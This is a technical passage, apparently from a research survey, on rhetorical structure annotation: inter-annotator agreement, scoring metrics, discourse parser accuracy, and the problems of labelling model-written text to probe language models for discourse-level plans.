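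Marcu (2000) tries to connect rhetorical and intentional structure formally. For one short text, the same judgments about which relations hold allow five valid trees if one ignores intentions. Marcu then asks which main intention goes with each tree and which purposes would dominate which in Grosz and Sidner's theory. This helps make analyses explicit, but it also reveals a circularity in treating the tree as evidence of a plan. If an analyst needs a hypothesis about the writer's intention to choose among the five trees, the chosen tree is not independent evidence for that hypothesis.

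Others gave up the idea that each text has a unique tree. In a January 2000 message to the RST mailing list, *Mutiple levels/analyses*, a linguist wrote that RST need not provide "the one true analysis for each text". The message suggests that the problem is worst in dialogue, where the other party keeps disrupting the speaker's goals. Moore and Pollack's bookshelf example comes from a conversation with a hidden motive, and an openly argued newspaper column should cause fewer conflicts between the two levels. Their objection is therefore weaker against a study of essays than against one of dialogue, or of fiction in which characters deceive each other.

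Even an essay with a single obvious tree does not show when its structure arose. Suppose a columnist submits only units 1 to 3 of the Mill Street text, then adds units 4 to 6 after an editor asks about the shops. The published paragraph has the same tree as if the columnist had outlined the objection and the answer in advance. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that analysts have the text, its context and their knowledge of the culture, but no direct access to the writer.

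### When the writer is a language model

Annotators can apply the same definitions to a paragraph that a language model wrote. They only have to find it plausible that a writer would have used a passage to a certain effect, and they can judge that whether or not the model has anything like purposes. According to the RST site, virtually every carefully written text has an analysis that includes all of its parts. Because the method yields a tree for almost any fluent text, it cannot distinguish texts with a plan behind them from texts without one.

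A rhetorical tree can correctly describe how the parts of a text relate without correctly describing any internal state that the model had before it wrote them. The Mill Street text shows how this can happen.

Suppose that three models produce the paragraph word for word. At the end of unit 3, model A has a state that represents both the coming objection and the reply to it, and this state causes the model to write them. Model B represents only what it has already written. It tends to follow a proposal with reasons, reasons with an objection, and an objection with a reply, but it has no representation of the reply until the objection is on the page. Model C is following an outline in its prompt, so the user, not the model, fixed the structure early. Annotators who see only the paragraph will correctly assign the same tree to all three texts.

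In terms of probability, if annotators see nothing but the text, then

P(state | text, tree) = P(state | text)

where "state" is whatever the model had represented at the end of unit 3. The tree may help a researcher notice something in the text, but it contains no further information about the model. Anyone unsure whether the author was A, B or C should be exactly as unsure after reading the annotation.

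The text can contain hints of the writer's plan. If unit 1 had read "Despite what its shop owners say, the city should close Mill Street to cars", the writer would clearly have had the objection in mind from the start. But any reader could find that hint in the prefix without looking inside the model. In the actual paragraph, nothing in units 1 to 3 depends on units 4 to 6, and the writer could have stopped after mentioning the cyclists.

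The random choice of tokens creates a further difficulty. Suppose that a model has written units 1 to 5, ending with "because they fear losing customers" and a comma, and gives "but" a probability of 0.6 and "so" a probability of 0.2. If the program picks "but", the model goes on to the sales on Oak Street, and the owners' fear is a point that the writer concedes and then answers. If the program picks "so", the model writes "so the closure should begin with weekends", and the fear becomes the reason for a compromise. An annotator would label units 4–5 differently in the two cases.

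Both trees describe their texts correctly. But the model and the prefix are the same in the two runs, so every hidden state up to the comma is identical. If each tree also correctly recorded the model's plan at that point, the same state would have to be both a definite plan for a rebuttal and a definite plan for a compromise. The state might instead favor the rebuttal, with the compromise in the second run arising by chance, or it might favor neither. We can't tell which from the trees.

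A human writer can have a plan that never appears in the text, just as someone planning a surprise party can have it in mind without mentioning it. Two runs of the same language model with identical prefixes cannot hide different plans in this way. Researchers can also record the model's internal states at the end of unit 3, which they cannot do for a columnist. A claim that the model has a plan must rest on those states and be tested against a text-only baseline and by intervention.

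Such a test still uses the tree to label what the model eventually wrote. For that purpose, the tree only needs to describe the text correctly, though this already assumes that careful annotators would give the same paragraph much the same tree.

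## How far annotators agree

Researchers train and test a probe on annotators' labels, so the result depends on how reliable those labels are. Corpus builders check reliability by having two or more people annotate the same text independently. Annotators nearly always agree on where one discourse unit ends and the next begins, but they agree much less often on which relation joins two passages. A test of discourse-level plans needs those relations, especially the ones between long passages.

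### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It misleads when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators decide which of 100 links are concessions. Each picks ten, but only five of their picks are the same. They disagree about ten links in total, so raw agreement is 90%, even though each annotator rejects half of the other's concessions.

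*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that the two would reach by chance if they kept their own proportions of labels but assigned them at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both annotators would choose "concession" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases and "other" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two annotators. Researchers disagree about how high these values should be. *Introducing Rhetorical Parallelism Detection* (2023) cites one tradition that requires at least 0.67 and another in which 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial".

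Kappa works best with a fixed list of items. Annotators who mark passages in a text choose the items themselves, so there is no clear count of the passages that both left unmarked. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) gives this as the reason for using F-scores instead. To calculate an F-score, a researcher treats the first annotator's items as the answer key. Precision is the share of the second annotator's items that are in the key, recall is the share of the key that the second annotator found, and the F-score is their harmonic mean.

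A binary tree over *n* EDUs has *n* − 1 spans, one for each join. If both annotators start from the same EDUs, their trees have the same number of spans, so the F-score is the proportion of spans that the two trees share.

Suppose a second annotator of the Mill Street text treats units 2–3 and 4–6 as two equal arguments and attaches the pair to unit 1. This annotator also sees a contrast where the first saw a concession, and thinks the arguments provide motivation to act rather than evidence.

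| Span | First annotator | Second annotator | What matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | List, two nuclei | List, two nuclei | Everything |
| 4–5 | Cause, nucleus first | Cause, nucleus first | Everything |
| 4–6 | Concession, nucleus last | Contrast, two nuclei | Span |
| 1–6 | Evidence, nucleus first | Motivation, nucleus first | Span and nuclearity |
| 1–3 | Evidence, nucleus first | No such span | Nothing |
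| 2–6 | No such span | List, two nuclei | Nothing |

Each tree has five spans. Four appear in both trees, so the span score is 0.8. Three of those four also have the same nuclearity (0.6), and two have the same relation (0.4). A relation counts only if the span matches, so a low relation score can come from disagreement about grouping as well as labels.

### Agreement in the main corpora

Carlson, Marcu and Okurowski, in *Building a Discourse-Tagged Corpus in the Framework of Rhetorical Structure Theory*, describe how they made RST-DT, the Wall Street Journal treebank. The annotators were professional language analysts who trained together and worked from a manual of more than 80 pages. Of the 385 articles, 53 were each annotated by two people. The table gives the average kappa for three of the annotators near the start of the project and at the end, when they worked without prepared EDUs.

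| Decision | April 2000 | January 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| EDU boundaries | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Spans | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Nuclearity | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Relations, full set of 78 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Relations, grouped into 16 classes | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Practice and better guidelines probably explain much of the improvement, but the April articles were also nearly twice as long. Grouping the relations into classes raised kappa by a surprisingly small 0.03, which suggests that most confusions were not between similar relations in the same class, such as evidence and reason. Agreement also varied between pairs of annotators, with kappa for relations ranging from 0.60 to 0.79 in the final results.

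*How much progress have we made on RST discourse parsing?* (Morey, Muller and Asher, 2017) gives F-scores out of 100 for the 53 articles, with 78.7 for spans, 66.8 for nuclearity and 57.1 for relations. These scores are not comparable with the kappas, which were calculated differently and from fewer articles. When two annotators drew the same span, they gave it the same relation about 73% of the time (57.1 / 78.7).

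For GUM, the mixed-genre corpus, Zeldes and colleagues measured agreement on what eRST adds to the tree. Two annotators reached an F-score of 92.3 for finding connectives and 90 for deciding which relation each one signals. Agreement was much lower on the secondary links, which may cross the tree. In a first experiment on 24 documents, annotators agreed on the endpoints of 31% of these links and on the relation in 22%. Many disagreements were about whether "And" or "So" at the start of a sentence counted as a connective, or whether a span should include a citation at its end. After they made the guidelines more explicit, agreement on 12 more documents rose to 53% for endpoints and 41% for relations.

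For the main trees, they use RST-DT's 57.1 as their human benchmark. Double annotation of trees is expensive, and *GENTLE* (2023), which presents a small test corpus in the style of GUM, left it out because annotators would have had to do whole documents. The nearest thing to a figure for GUM comes from *GCDT* (2022), which presents a Chinese treebank with the same set of relations and reports 84.3 for spans, 66.2 for nuclearity and 57.8 for relations. These scores are no worse than RST-DT's, which is encouraging because the texts are longer and more varied, but they come from only five documents.

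PDTB-style annotation does not require a tree, but naming relations is still difficult. *GDTB* (2024) compares automatic annotations in this style with a manually corrected test set of 1,531 relations, and reports an overall F-score of 92. Where there is no connective, the text spans match almost 95% of the time, but the spans and relation both match less than 85% of the time. These figures do not measure agreement between two people working independently. For that, *GDTB* cites one study with 79% agreement and another in which crowd workers reached 60%, with a kappa of 0.45. The crowd workers used the most detailed set of labels, so their lower agreement does not show that they were less careful.

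Argument schemes have fewer labels, and annotators generally agree well on the main claim. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), Fleiss' kappa was 0.88 for major claims, 0.83 for premises, 0.64 for the claims in between, and above 0.7 for support and attack relations. Agreement on relations was lower for school essays. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.81 for argument components but 0.58 for the relations between them. Some of the lower agreement on relations arose earlier, because annotators who had marked different components could hardly agree on how to link them.

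### How the metric changes the human ceiling

Researchers often treat human agreement as the highest score a program could reach. Morey and colleagues showed that this limit depends heavily on how one counts spans. Most earlier work on RST parsers had used RST-Parseval, which counts every EDU as a span and leaves out the span for the whole text. For a text with *n* EDUs, that gives 2*n* − 2 spans instead of *n* − 1. Since parsers usually received the correct EDUs, about half of the scored spans were correct before the parser did anything.

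If both trees have the same EDUs, the effect on the span score is exact:

older span score = (1 + stricter span score) / 2

The two Mill Street trees score 0.8 on the stricter measure and 0.9 on the older one. On the older measure, two large trees with almost no groupings in common would still score about 0.5.

Relation scores also rise, but for a different reason. The older measure labels the parts of each join rather than the join itself, and it gives most nuclei the placeholder label "span". Annotators who agree on which part is the nucleus therefore often get credit for a matching relation label too. For the Mill Street trees, the relation score rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

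Morey and colleagues rescored nine parsers from 2013 to 2017 in both ways. The table compares the best result on each measure with human agreement.

| | Human, older | Best parser, older | Human, stricter | Best parser, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span | 88.3 | 84.3 | 78.7 | 68.6 |
| Nuclearity | 77.3 | 69.4 | 66.8 | 55.9 |
| Relation | 65.4 | 57.8 | 57.1 | 46.8 |
| All three | 64.7 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 46.3 |

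The best parser was four points behind people at grouping text into spans on the older measure, and ten points behind on the stricter one. Scores also depended on how they were averaged. Some research groups had pooled the spans of all documents, while others had scored each document and averaged the results, which gave higher numbers. Published results had suggested that newer neural parsers closed 51% of the gap between older parsers and people on labeled trees, but the figure fell to 16% when all scores were averaged the same way.

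A probing study that compares its score with human agreement needs to use the same measure for both. A relation score of 60 would be above human agreement on one of these measures and below it on the other.

### Agreement on long spans

A single score for a whole tree is a poor measure of agreement on long spans, because there are so few of them. A perfectly balanced tree for a text of 64 EDUs, slightly longer than the average RST-DT article, has 32 spans of two units, 16 of four, eight of eight, four of 16, two of 32, and one for the whole text. Two annotators could agree on every span of up to eight units but group the eight-unit spans in entirely different ways. They would still share 57 of 63 spans, a score of 90%, while disagreeing about how the document is organized at every level above the paragraph. Real trees are less regular, but most of their spans are short too.

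For RST-DT, neither Carlson and colleagues nor Morey and colleagues report human agreement by span size, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to test for plans. Carlson and colleagues do say that their annotators found it fairly easy to choose a relation between clauses, harder between sentences and "extremely difficult when linking large segments". The guidelines also gave less help at the higher levels, which left room for differences of personal style. Annotators of a Persian corpus had similar trouble, according to *Persian Rhetorical Structure Theory* (2021). When they could not tell which of two large spans was the nucleus, they asked which one they would want in a summary.

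*AI2D-RST* (2019) breaks agreement down by level, but for diagrams rather than prose. Five annotators labeled 227 relations in primary school science diagrams. Kappa was 0.77 for relations at the bottom of the tree and fell over the next levels up. It was high again at the top, though on a very small sample. The annotators saw a finished tree and only had to name its relations, so the study does not show whether they would have drawn the same large spans themselves. Parsers also do worse on larger spans. Those that Gessler and Zeldes tested found over 90% of two-unit spans in RST-DT, but at most 59% of spans with nine to 16 units. People probably show a decline too, though theirs may well be smaller.

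Some disagreements about large spans may not matter. In *A Dependency Perspective on RST Discourse Parsing and Evaluation*, Morey, Muller and Asher (2018) consider a nucleus with a satellite on each side. An annotator can attach either satellite first. The order changes the intermediate span, but both satellites relate to the same nucleus either way. Scores based on spans count the different orders as a disagreement. Similarly, a program that can only join two units at a time has to split a list of three items into a pair and a single item, and two equally good ways of doing so produce different spans.

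Morey and colleagues therefore prefer to represent a tree as direct links between EDUs and to count how many links two analyses share. They doubt that the large spans have a clear meaning. If they are right, a probe should predict which earlier unit the next passage will attach to, and by which relation, instead of which large span it will belong to. This target would be cleaner, but a single link gives less information about the passage's role in the whole document, which is what a discourse-level plan would concern.

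### Why annotators disagree

The wording of a text often does not settle which relations hold between its parts. GUM has about 23 connectives for every 100 relations. When Zeldes and colleagues also counted the other signals that eRST records, they found at least one signal for 63% of relations. Conditions and attributions nearly always have one, compared with 56% of adversative relations, which include concession, and 42% of explanations, which include evidence. So annotators have the fewest signals for some of the relations that matter most in an argument. They also do not always notice the same signals. One annotator took "cactus" and "pads" as related words that linked two items in a list, and the other missed the connection.

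Two relations can also hold at once, as in Moore and Pollack's example of the president and the bill. Annotators who must choose one will sometimes differ without either being wrong. In *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017), annotators chose a pattern, such as an argument from consequences, to explain why one statement supports or attacks another, and reached a kappa of only 0.45. Of 145 disagreements checked later, 78 (54%) were judged acceptable, mainly because the relation had more than one reasonable interpretation or because of small mistakes. The eRST links suggest that some relations are more prone to such disagreement than others. About 10% of the concessions in GUM and 14% of the results are secondary links, which an annotator using plain RST would have had to leave out or choose over another relation.

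The task affects how much people agree. Untrained workers cannot apply dozens of technical definitions, so researchers may ask them to insert a connective instead. *AI2D-RST* mentions one such procedure, by Yung and colleagues. Between the first two sentences of the Mill Street text, most people would probably accept "because", which fits evidence, motivation and cause equally well. The same people might disagree a good deal if they had to choose among those three relations. High agreement on the connective therefore does not make the labels more useful for a test that needs to distinguish the relations.

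Agreement within one scheme also does not measure agreement between schemes. Two teams can each reach perfect internal agreement and still use labels that do not match, such as RST's list and the PDTB's conjunction for units 2 and 3 of the Mill Street text. Eichin and colleagues cite two attempts to map RST-DT labels onto PDTB labels, by Demberg and colleagues and by Costa and colleagues, but a mapping cannot recover a distinction that one group of annotators never made.

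### Error or information

Corpus builders have mostly treated disagreement as error. Carlson and colleagues' annotators labeled a document separately, met to compare their trees, agreed on new rules and labeled the document again. This approach is reasonable because a probe should not learn from confusion about matters such as whether to include a citation. Agreement on eRST's secondary links improved after a revision of the guidelines, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from vague instructions.

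Annotators who discuss cases with each other develop habits that are not in the manual. *AI2D-RST*, whose annotators worked this way, acknowledges that such shared knowledge raises agreement but makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce. A high kappa may therefore partly measure how well a team has learned to think alike. If the trees are supposed to describe the text, it is more relevant whether a new team with the same manual would produce the same trees.

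The alternative is to keep all the answers. Suppose that ten annotators label the link between the Mill Street proposal and its supporting arguments, and six choose evidence while four choose motivation. A majority vote would record "evidence" and discard the rest. A researcher could instead train the probe on the distribution (0.6, 0.4) with the usual loss function:

loss = −Σₖ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *q*ₖ is the share of annotators who chose label *k*, and *p*ₖ is the probability the probe assigns to it. Suppose one probe assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two labels, and another assigns 0.99 and 0.01. The second probe has a much lower loss against the majority label (0.01 compared with 0.51) but a higher loss against the full distribution (1.85 compared with 0.67). If a model's hidden state reflected both purposes, training the probe on the majority label would push it to ignore one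 of them.

A distribution of labels requires many annotators per link, whereas most RST-DT articles had one. It also mixes real ambiguity with carelessness. A method called MACE is meant to separate the two by estimating how often each annotator answers in earnest rather than at random. In *AI2D-RST*, its estimates for discourse relations ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. But MACE assumes that each item has one true label, so a careful annotator who often favors a minority interpretation could look unreliable.

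It seems right to fix disagreements that clearer instructions would remove and to keep those that remain after annotators have heard each other's reasons. When two annotations were both acceptable, the 2017 argument corpus kept one at random and lost the other.

### What noise does to a probe's score

Even a perfect probe cannot match labels that contain mistakes. A simple model gives a rough idea of the limit. Suppose that every link has one correct label out of K. An annotator chooses it with probability *a*, and otherwise picks one of the K − 1 wrong labels, all equally likely. Two annotators who work independently agree if both are right, or if both make the same mistake:

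agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)² / (K − 1)

With 18 labels and an agreement of 0.65, *a* is about 0.805, so a probe that always found the correct label would score about 80.5% against one annotator's labels. This is only an illustration, because some labels are much more common than others, annotators make certain mistakes more often than others (such as labeling a concession as a contrast), and some links have no single correct label.

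Still, the model shows that a probe can score above the human agreement rate. That rate is 0.65 because both annotators make mistakes, whereas a perfect probe loses points only for the mistakes of the one annotator it is compared with. A program that scores above human agreement may therefore still make many mistakes. Parsers have now passed human agreement on RST-DT, where the best full score in Gessler and Zeldes's tests was 57.3, compared with 55.0 for people on a somewhat different set of articles. This doesn't mean that parsers understand the articles better than the annotators did.

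Noise also shrinks the differences between probes. If a probe finds the correct label with probability *r*, and its mistakes are independent of the annotator's and evenly spread, its measured score will be:

score = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) / (K − 1)

If a probe is right 60% of the time and a text-only baseline 50%, their measured scores would be about 49% and 41%, so a ten-point advantage would look like eight. In a corpus of a few hundred documents, that reduction could make a real effect hard to distinguish from chance.

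Random annotation errors make a good probe look worse than it is, but systematic habits can make a probe look better than it is. For example, if 60 of 100 links with the word "but" are concessions and 40 are contrasts, annotators who follow a rule of thumb and label them all as concessions will agree perfectly. A probe that only detects "but" will then score 100%, although it is right about only 60 links. A probe that can tell the two relations apart will score 60%. The problem would not show up in the agreement figures, because the annotators share the habit.

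Annotators have habits of this kind. In the 2017 argument corpus, one annotator tended to choose "other" or the first pattern on the list. When two relations fit, the Persian annotators' rule was to choose the more specific one. People who correct a program's output may also leave too much of it in place. Zeldes and colleagues compared automatically marked signals with a human correction of them and found an F-score of 88, while two human annotators reached only 81 with each other. The researchers suspect that people rarely delete a suggested signal unless it is clearly wrong. A probe trained on corrected output may therefore learn some of the program's biases as well as the annotators' habits.

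Annotators' habits can distort a test of plans when those habits are predictable from the text so far. If a team labels the last paragraphs of news stories as background whenever it is unsure, a probe can score well just by detecting that the story is nearly over. A text-only baseline offers some protection, since it can learn the same habit and will then score well too. Researchers can also train the probe on one team's documents and test it on documents that another team annotated under its own guidelines, where following the first team's habits no longer raises the score.

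## Getting labels for text that a model writes

Experts have drawn discourse trees for texts by people, but a model's discourse-level plan concerns text that the model will write. A researcher can run the model on an annotated newspaper article, which has good labels, but someone other than the model wrote the continuation. Or the researcher can let the model write the continuation, but then a person or program has to annotate it.

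### Human text or model text

A model's hidden states depend only on the prefix, so they are the same at the end of unit 3 of the Mill Street text whether the model read units 1 to 3 or wrote them in the same context. On human text, though, the probe's label describes how the columnist continued, and the model might have continued differently.

People and language models can differ a lot in how they order an argument. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares opinion essays by both. In its New York Times data, a proposal followed a paragraph of support 12.3% of the time in human essays and 29.4% of the time in model essays. A probe trained on the human essays would learn the lower rate. If the model's state represented a proposal it was about to make, training would penalize the probe for predicting one whenever the columnist had continued with more support.

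Probing a model on human text measures how well its states predict what a person would write. This is a reasonable place to start, especially for a model trained only to predict text, which should continue an article much as a person would. It is less suitable for a chat assistant, because further training has changed how it writes. For either kind of model, testing whether a state affects the writing requires model text, because the researcher has to change the state and see what the model writes.

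When a model writes the text, it determines the role of the next passage. The researcher can generate the texts, get them labeled, and then run the model over them again with their original prompts to collect the hidden states, but getting the labels is difficult.

One compromise is to have people annotate a sample. *A Novel Corpus of Discourse Structure in Humans and Computers* (Hemmatian, Feucht and colleagues, 2021) does this for news and online discussions about legalizing marijuana. The researchers used human articles to prompt two models, GPT-3 and Grover (a version of GPT-2 adapted to news). Trained assistants then labeled the relations between clauses in both the human and the generated text. The corpus has about 27,000 clauses, but only 60 of its documents come from GPT-3. Agreement between annotators was modest, with an alpha between 0.45 and 0.52.

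The annotators also needed a way to mark relations that made no sense. For example, a model might write "although" between two clauses that do not conflict. More than a third of Grover's causes, contrasts and violated expectations were incoherent, as were up to half of some types of relation in GPT-3's texts. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but an annotation scheme for model text should still let annotators say that no relation holds. Otherwise, RST analysts may supply a relation that isn't there, because they look for a plausible purpose behind every part of a text.

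### How a discourse parser works

Training a probe may take thousands of labeled texts, more than experts can annotate, so most of the labels would have to come from a discourse parser. A parser cuts the text into EDUs, groups them into spans and labels each join. Many parsers group from the bottom up with two actions. *Shift* puts the next unit on a stack, and *reduce* joins the top two items on the stack and labels the join. The first annotator's tree for the Mill Street text takes these steps:

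```
shift 1, shift 2, shift 3
reduce → 2–3   list, two nuclei
reduce → 1–3   evidence, nucleus first
shift 4, shift 5
reduce → 4–5   cause, nucleus first
shift 6
reduce → 4–6   concession, nucleus last
reduce → 1–6   evidence, nucleus first
```

A text with *n* EDUs always takes *n* shifts and *n* − 1 reduces. The hard part is deciding when to reduce. If the parser had built span 4–6 before joining unit 1 to span 2–3, it could have joined 2–3 to 4–6 instead and produced the second annotator's tree.

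Other parsers work from the top down. They start with the whole text, choose the best place to split it (here between units 3 and 4), and then split each part in the same way. Both kinds of parser usually take the highest-scoring action at each step and never go back, so one early mistake can make several spans wrong.

### How accurate parsers are

Gessler and Zeldes compared three families of parsers on the same data, with the stricter way of counting spans:

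- *Encoder-based parsers* use a model that reads the text in both directions, so that a token's vector can draw on later words. Small added components choose the splits and labels.
- *Fine-tuned generative parsers* are ordinary language models that have learned from a treebank to write out the tree as a sequence of actions.
- *Prompted models* get instructions and five worked examples but no training.

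The table gives the "full" score, which counts a join only if its span, nuclearity and relation are all correct.

| Parser and number of parameters | RST-DT, raw text | RST-DT, correct EDUs given | GUM, raw text | GUM, correct EDUs given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 150 million | 48.6 | 52.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Encoder, 1 billion | 52.0 | 56.5 | 46.3 | 51.4 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 4, 31 billion | 55.1 | 57.2 | 43.9 | 48.0 |
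| Fine-tuned Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | 54.9 | 57.3 | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| Prompted DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion | 28.2 | 25.2 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Prompted Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | 24.0 | 28.1 | 15.3 | 20.1 |

The score of 55.1 on RST-DT is a record for parsing raw text, up from 53.5 for Chistova's parser. It is also about the same as the agreement between two people on that corpus. Scores on GUM are lower, partly because the parsers had to choose among 32 relations there instead of 18 classes. They also grouped the text less accurately on GUM, where the best span score on raw text was 72.3, compared with 76.7 on RST-DT.

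Small encoders are attractive for labeling. When Gessler and Zeldes trained matched pairs of models with a billion parameters each, the encoder scored 52.0 on RST-DT and the generative model 39.6. Generative parsers needed about 30 times as many parameters to match the encoder's performance. However, generative parsers are better at finding EDU boundaries, which partly explains why they score higher on raw text.

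The prompted models did worse than the smallest encoder. DeepSeek's output was malformed for nine of the 38 RST-DT test articles, each of which scored zero. Malformed output can't fully explain the low scores, because the Qwen model scored even lower with a grammar that prevented it from producing malformed trees. Gessler and Zeldes used models with public weights so that others could repeat the work, so we don't know how the strongest proprietary models would do.

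Prompted parsing has improved. *Can we obtain significant success in RST discourse parsing* (2024) reports a span score of 9.27 for Llama 2 without training, whereas the prompted Qwen model reached 60.9 with the correct EDUs. *Disco-RAG* (2026) reports 70.4 for spans and 58.6 for relations on RST-DT from an untrained prompted parser, close to the trained parsers' scores. It is unclear why this result is so much better than those of Gessler and Zeldes. People who judged the parser's trees for passages from 30 other test items found 72% acceptable, but this is a more lenient test than comparing the parser's trees with ones they drew themselves.

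### Large spans

A parser's overall score, like a human agreement score, mostly reflects short spans. Gessler and Zeldes also measured what share of the annotators' spans each parser found at each size, with the correct EDUs supplied. These are the results for RST-DT:

| EDUs in the span | 2 | 3–4 | 5–8 | 9–16 | 17–32 | 33 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 1 billion | 93.8% | 85.7% | 70.7% | 58.7% | 54.5% | 33.0% |
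| Fine-tuned Gemma 4 | 93.8% | 88.1% | 69.1% | 50.5% | 33.6% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 | 93.2% | 86.0% | 72.8% | 53.8% | 44.8% | 25.2% |

Weaker parsers did about as well on two-unit spans but found only 24% to 42% of spans with nine to 16 units, roughly the length of a long paragraph or two. All these figures count spans regardless of their labels. When the nuclearity and relation also had to be right, the encoders found only 16% to 19% of the spans of 17 to 32 units on GUM, and the two large generative parsers found 7% to 11%.

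A passage's role in the whole document depends on every join between it and the top of the tree. Suppose this path runs through spans of four, 12 and 24 units. If errors were independent, the billion-parameter encoder would find all three spans about 27% of the time (0.857 × 0.587 × 0.545), not counting labeling mistakes. Errors tend to cluster, so this is only a rough estimate, but automatic labels for large-scale structure are clearly much less reliable than a score of 55 suggests.

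Liu and Zeldes (2023), in *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?*, tested whether a parser can find the most central unit of a document, such as the proposal to close Mill Street. This is close to a test of large-scale structure. A parser trained and tested on RST-DT found the central unit in 84% of articles, probably helped by the fact that news articles usually put their main point first. A parser trained on RST-DT and tested on GUM found it in one of 24 documents. Newer parsers may well do better, but anyone who wants to use the central unit as a label should check this.

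Labeling the relations between passages is less of a problem than grouping the passages. When the fine-tuned Qwen parser found the right span in RST-DT, it also chose the right relation about 75% of the time (58.6 / 78.3), slightly more often than a second human annotator does. A study of plans could therefore avoid much of the error by choosing the passages to compare in advance, such as each paragraph and the one before it, and using a program only to name the relation.

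### Labeling pairs of passages

Sediqin and Argamon's *RAG-RST* (2026) uses Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, to label given pairs of units. The program finds annotated pairs in GUM that resemble the new pair and adds up to 50 of them, with their labels, to the prompt. This raised the F-score for relations from 0.738 to 0.788 and for nuclearity from 0.794 to 0.846. Using more than 50 examples made the results worse.

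These scores are far higher than 55.1, but the task is easier because the program does not have to find the pairs. Sediqin and Argamon also measured them on the development articles they had used to choose the number of examples. For complete trees, they report a full score of 67.4 using the older way of counting, on which human agreement is 64.7. Some of the published scores in their comparison use the stricter count, so the size of their improvement is uncertain.

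Other tests of prompted models on given pairs have been less encouraging. Li and Carenini found that GPT-5-mini scored 46.6 on RST relations, compared with 64.9 for a trained system with fewer than four billion parameters. On GUM-style eRST relations, the scores were 36.0 and 71.8. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026), which concerns dialogue, tested prompted models including the newer GPT-5.5. None scored above 0.72, while a fine-tuned parser reached 0.79. The prompted models did better on two relations, conditional and explanation.

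Prompting works better with some narrower schemes. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), agreement on the overall structure of spoken stories was 0.794 between the best model and people, compared with 0.872 between people. Having the model annotate first and a person check the result cut annotation time by about 65%. However, people who correct suggested labels tend to leave too many unchanged, so the texts used to measure accuracy should be annotated from scratch.

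### From news to model prose

A parser's accuracy on one treebank does not always carry over to other kinds of text. Liu and Zeldes trained a parser on RST-DT and tested it on GUM, which uses the same rules for EDUs. The span score fell from 76.5 to 65.3 and the nuclearity score from 65.9 to 49.5. Even on GUM's news articles, the scores were only 71.0 and 57.5. A parser trained on GUM scored no lower on RST-DT than on GUM, but it did worse on RST-DT than a parser trained there.

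They then left one genre at a time out of the training data. Scores fell most on how-to guides, by more than nine points on every measure, partly because connectives can have different meanings in different genres. In news, "until" nearly always concerns time, but in a how-to guide it often states a condition, as in advice not to joke *until you're completely comfortable*. Across the left-out genres, the parser was right on about 87% of attributions but only 47% of adversative relations, 43% of explanations and 38% of causes. Those last three classes include most of what researchers studying argument would want to predict.

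Training a parser on more treebanks does not always help much. Chistova tested parsers on GENTLE, whose eight genres include legal documents, poetry and medical notes. A parser trained only on GUM got a full score of 38.6, and one trained on 18 treebanks got 39.4. Training on all 18 helped more with small treebanks. It raised the full score from 21.2 to 31.1 on the German newspaper commentaries of the Potsdam corpus, which are the closest match to the Mill Street text. That score is still low for labels used as ground truth.

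Model prose is also a genre of its own. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) finds that attribution and temporal RST relations are more common in human text, while elaboration and cause are more common in model text. The extra elaborations may help a parser, since they are among the easier relations to label, but causes are among the hardest.

Such differences are difficult to study with a parser alone. *Under the Surface* (2024) ran a parser on matched human and machine texts. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, it found more temporal and evaluation relations in the human texts and more background relations in the machine ones. The reviews may really differ in this way, or the parser may make different mistakes on human and machine text. Hand annotation settles such questions, and its results do not always agree with the general picture. Hemmatian and colleagues' annotators found fewer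 than half as many causes in GPT-3's texts as in the human ones. Models have changed a great deal since GPT-3, so this does not refute the newer result, but it is a good reason to check some texts by hand.

The regularity of model essays is also a problem. *Argument Collapse* found that models tend to open with a thesis, move on to support and end with a proposal, even when prompted for variety. Such essays may be easy to parse, but if the next paragraph's role is nearly always the usual one, a text-only baseline can guess it and a probe can't do much better.

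### Memorized texts and shared habits

Language models may have seen the treebanks during training. Gessler and Zeldes note that GUM and its trees are public, and that RST-DT trees appear in public collections of parser code. They did not test whether seeing the trees in training had raised their scores. If it did, parsers will be less accurate on newly written text than on either benchmark.

Memorization also affects tests on human text. A model that has memorized a Wall Street Journal article has information about the fifth paragraph while processing the second, and a probe might find it. That information would come from recall of the article rather than from a plan. GUM keeps growing, so researchers can avoid this problem by using documents that came out after the model's training data ended. Text that the model has just written has no published tree that the model could have memorized,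 though the text may still contain memorized passages.

A subtler risk arises when the labeling program resembles the model under test. Suppose a parser labels almost any sentence with a statistic as evidence, and the model's hidden state represents only that a statistic is coming, not what it is for. A probe could then predict "evidence" very well and beat a text-only baseline that couldn't tell a statistic was coming. Comparing the probe with the baseline guards against labels that are easy to guess from the prefix, but it doesn't show whether sentences labeled "evidence" actually serve as evidence.

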